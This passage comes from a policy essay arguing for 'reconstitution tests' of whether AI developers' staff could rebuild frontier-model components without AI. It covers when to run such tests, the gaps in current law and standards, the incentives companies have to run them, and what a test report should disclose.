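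Spending on agents is another clue to which components to test. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run agents in mid-August, and that researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If most of the heaviest users looked after large training runs, an outsider would have a good reason to test that component first. High spending doesn't prove that people have lost the skill, since an expert may be running many experiments at once.

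Developers could also use metrics to decide when to test. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose by about 25 percentage points, and an annual test could have missed the whole rise. If Anthropic had tested its staff after every ten-point rise, it would have held two tests in those six months. That might be too often for a full rebuild, but it would be reasonable for a three-day exercise on the hardest component.

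Companies may report the metrics and skip the tests. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some metrics take much more work than others. Tracing serious defects back to the human and automated checks that missed them would be one of the most revealing, but they expect it to take more effort than any other measure of oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish several figures on automation, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither has named a level at which it would limit anything. Companies could publish more and more charts and appear to be in control without anyone having to act on them.

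### What the law requires

No California, New York, Illinois or EU rule is known to require a reconstitution test. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes California and New York law as requiring frontier developers to test their models, publish a summary of the results and publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. These duties concern what models can do. The law also leaves developers to decide whether their frameworks include a test of staff, and a developer that includes one can drop it from the next version, as OpenAI did with its drills.

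The evidence on Illinois and the EU is less direct. Bodkin and colleagues cite the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as well as New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. They knew of no scheme that made development depend even on staff understanding their work, so they are very unlikely to have missed a requirement that staff rebuild that work without AI. Regulators might still interpret a general duty to manage risks as covering such a test.

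The closest EU provision, Article 14 of the AI Act, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits. Bodkin and colleagues find that it poorly specifies how deep this understanding must be. The article is also about overseeing a system, which a person can do competently without being able to build one.

Voluntary standards leave the same gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but its auditors check whether a company has the right processes, not whether its staff understand the systems. US regulators do examine people in some other industries, such as nuclear power, where plant operators need a licence. Engineers understand the principles of nuclear plants well, so examiners can know the right answers in advance, but nobody knows how quickly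 an unaided team should be able to rebuild a frontier model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, could provide a structure for running the tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The internal team could run a reconstitution test, the auditor could choose the component, and the committee could see the exclusions. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty and does not list staff who can work without AI among its controls.

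### Reasons of self-interest

A developer might keep the hardest component in the test because it expects to need the skill. OpenAI's pause in 2026 and Hugging Face's partial rebuild made a serious incident easier to imagine. Suppose Larkfield sees a 2% chance each year that it will have to rebuild from an old copy of its code, and expects that practised staff would then save it $500 million in lost time. Practice is worth $10 million a year, more than the $6.4 million in computing for a medium-sized model and three days of a large run. At a 1% chance, practice is worth only $5 million, which is less than the computing. Self-interest can therefore justify a respectable test, but the case depends heavily on a probability nobody knows, and managers who want to save money can choose the lower estimate.

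Customers who depend on a model want it to keep running. A bank or hospital might ask its supplier to prove that staff could restore the service without AI, and a large contract would give the supplier a strong reason to comply. But these customers care about serving an existing model, which is probably not the hardest component. Customer pressure could therefore produce a regular, well-funded test that leaves out training.

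Recruitment may be more promising. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. In his experience, those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's strategy, so the claim needs some caution. Engineers who worry about losing their skills might well prefer an employer that gives them paid time to practise. But Altman's promise and the narrower pilot that followed suggest that a competitor can announce a practice much faster than it can fully adopt it.

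Shared rules would directly ease competitive pressure, because every leading developer would lose a similar amount of time. Support for rules of this general kind grew quickly in autumn 2026. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory and to be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) commits OpenAI to seeking mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter on slowing the pace of development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

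None of this is support for reconstitution tests. Amodei's five principles for legislation include risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed, but not a test of staff working without AI. Such a test could be part of the audits, or a condition for letting AI take over more of the research.

A shared rule can also set a low standard for the test. The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they would naturally favour a test that all of them could pass. Once such a test became law, a developer that had been doing more might cut back to the legal minimum. A rule that specified how outsiders choose the components, rather than listing them, would be harder to weaken and wouldn't go out of date with each new model.

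### What a test report should disclose

The easiest countermeasure is a standard report. OpenAI has accepted the principle for tests of models. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the resources available and the checks on the results. A reconstitution test needs a similar list for the people being tested.

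The main purpose is to let a reader compare two years. If Larkfield's first report describes a large run on 25,000 chips and its second describes one on 1,024, the heading may be the same, but the change is obvious. Standard reports can become vague, so each entry should be a number, a name or a date wherever possible. An outside evaluator should confirm the entries, because a company could state the notice period or the number of attempts wrongly without any reader finding out. A report that allows a reader to recognise drift would disclose:

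- the scope, with every component the team attempted, taken from a list that someone outside the company keeps
- the exclusions, each with a reason and the date by which the company will test that component
- the tools allowed, including AI-built software and documents that AI wrote
- the scale, in people, chips and days, and the size of the model compared with the company's current one
- the notice staff had of the date, the component and the scenario, and how the organisers chose the team
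- the grader, who paid for the grading, and when the grader set the pass mark
- the result of every attempt, including the first, with the score, the pass mark and any hints
- every change in these points since the last test, who decided on it and why
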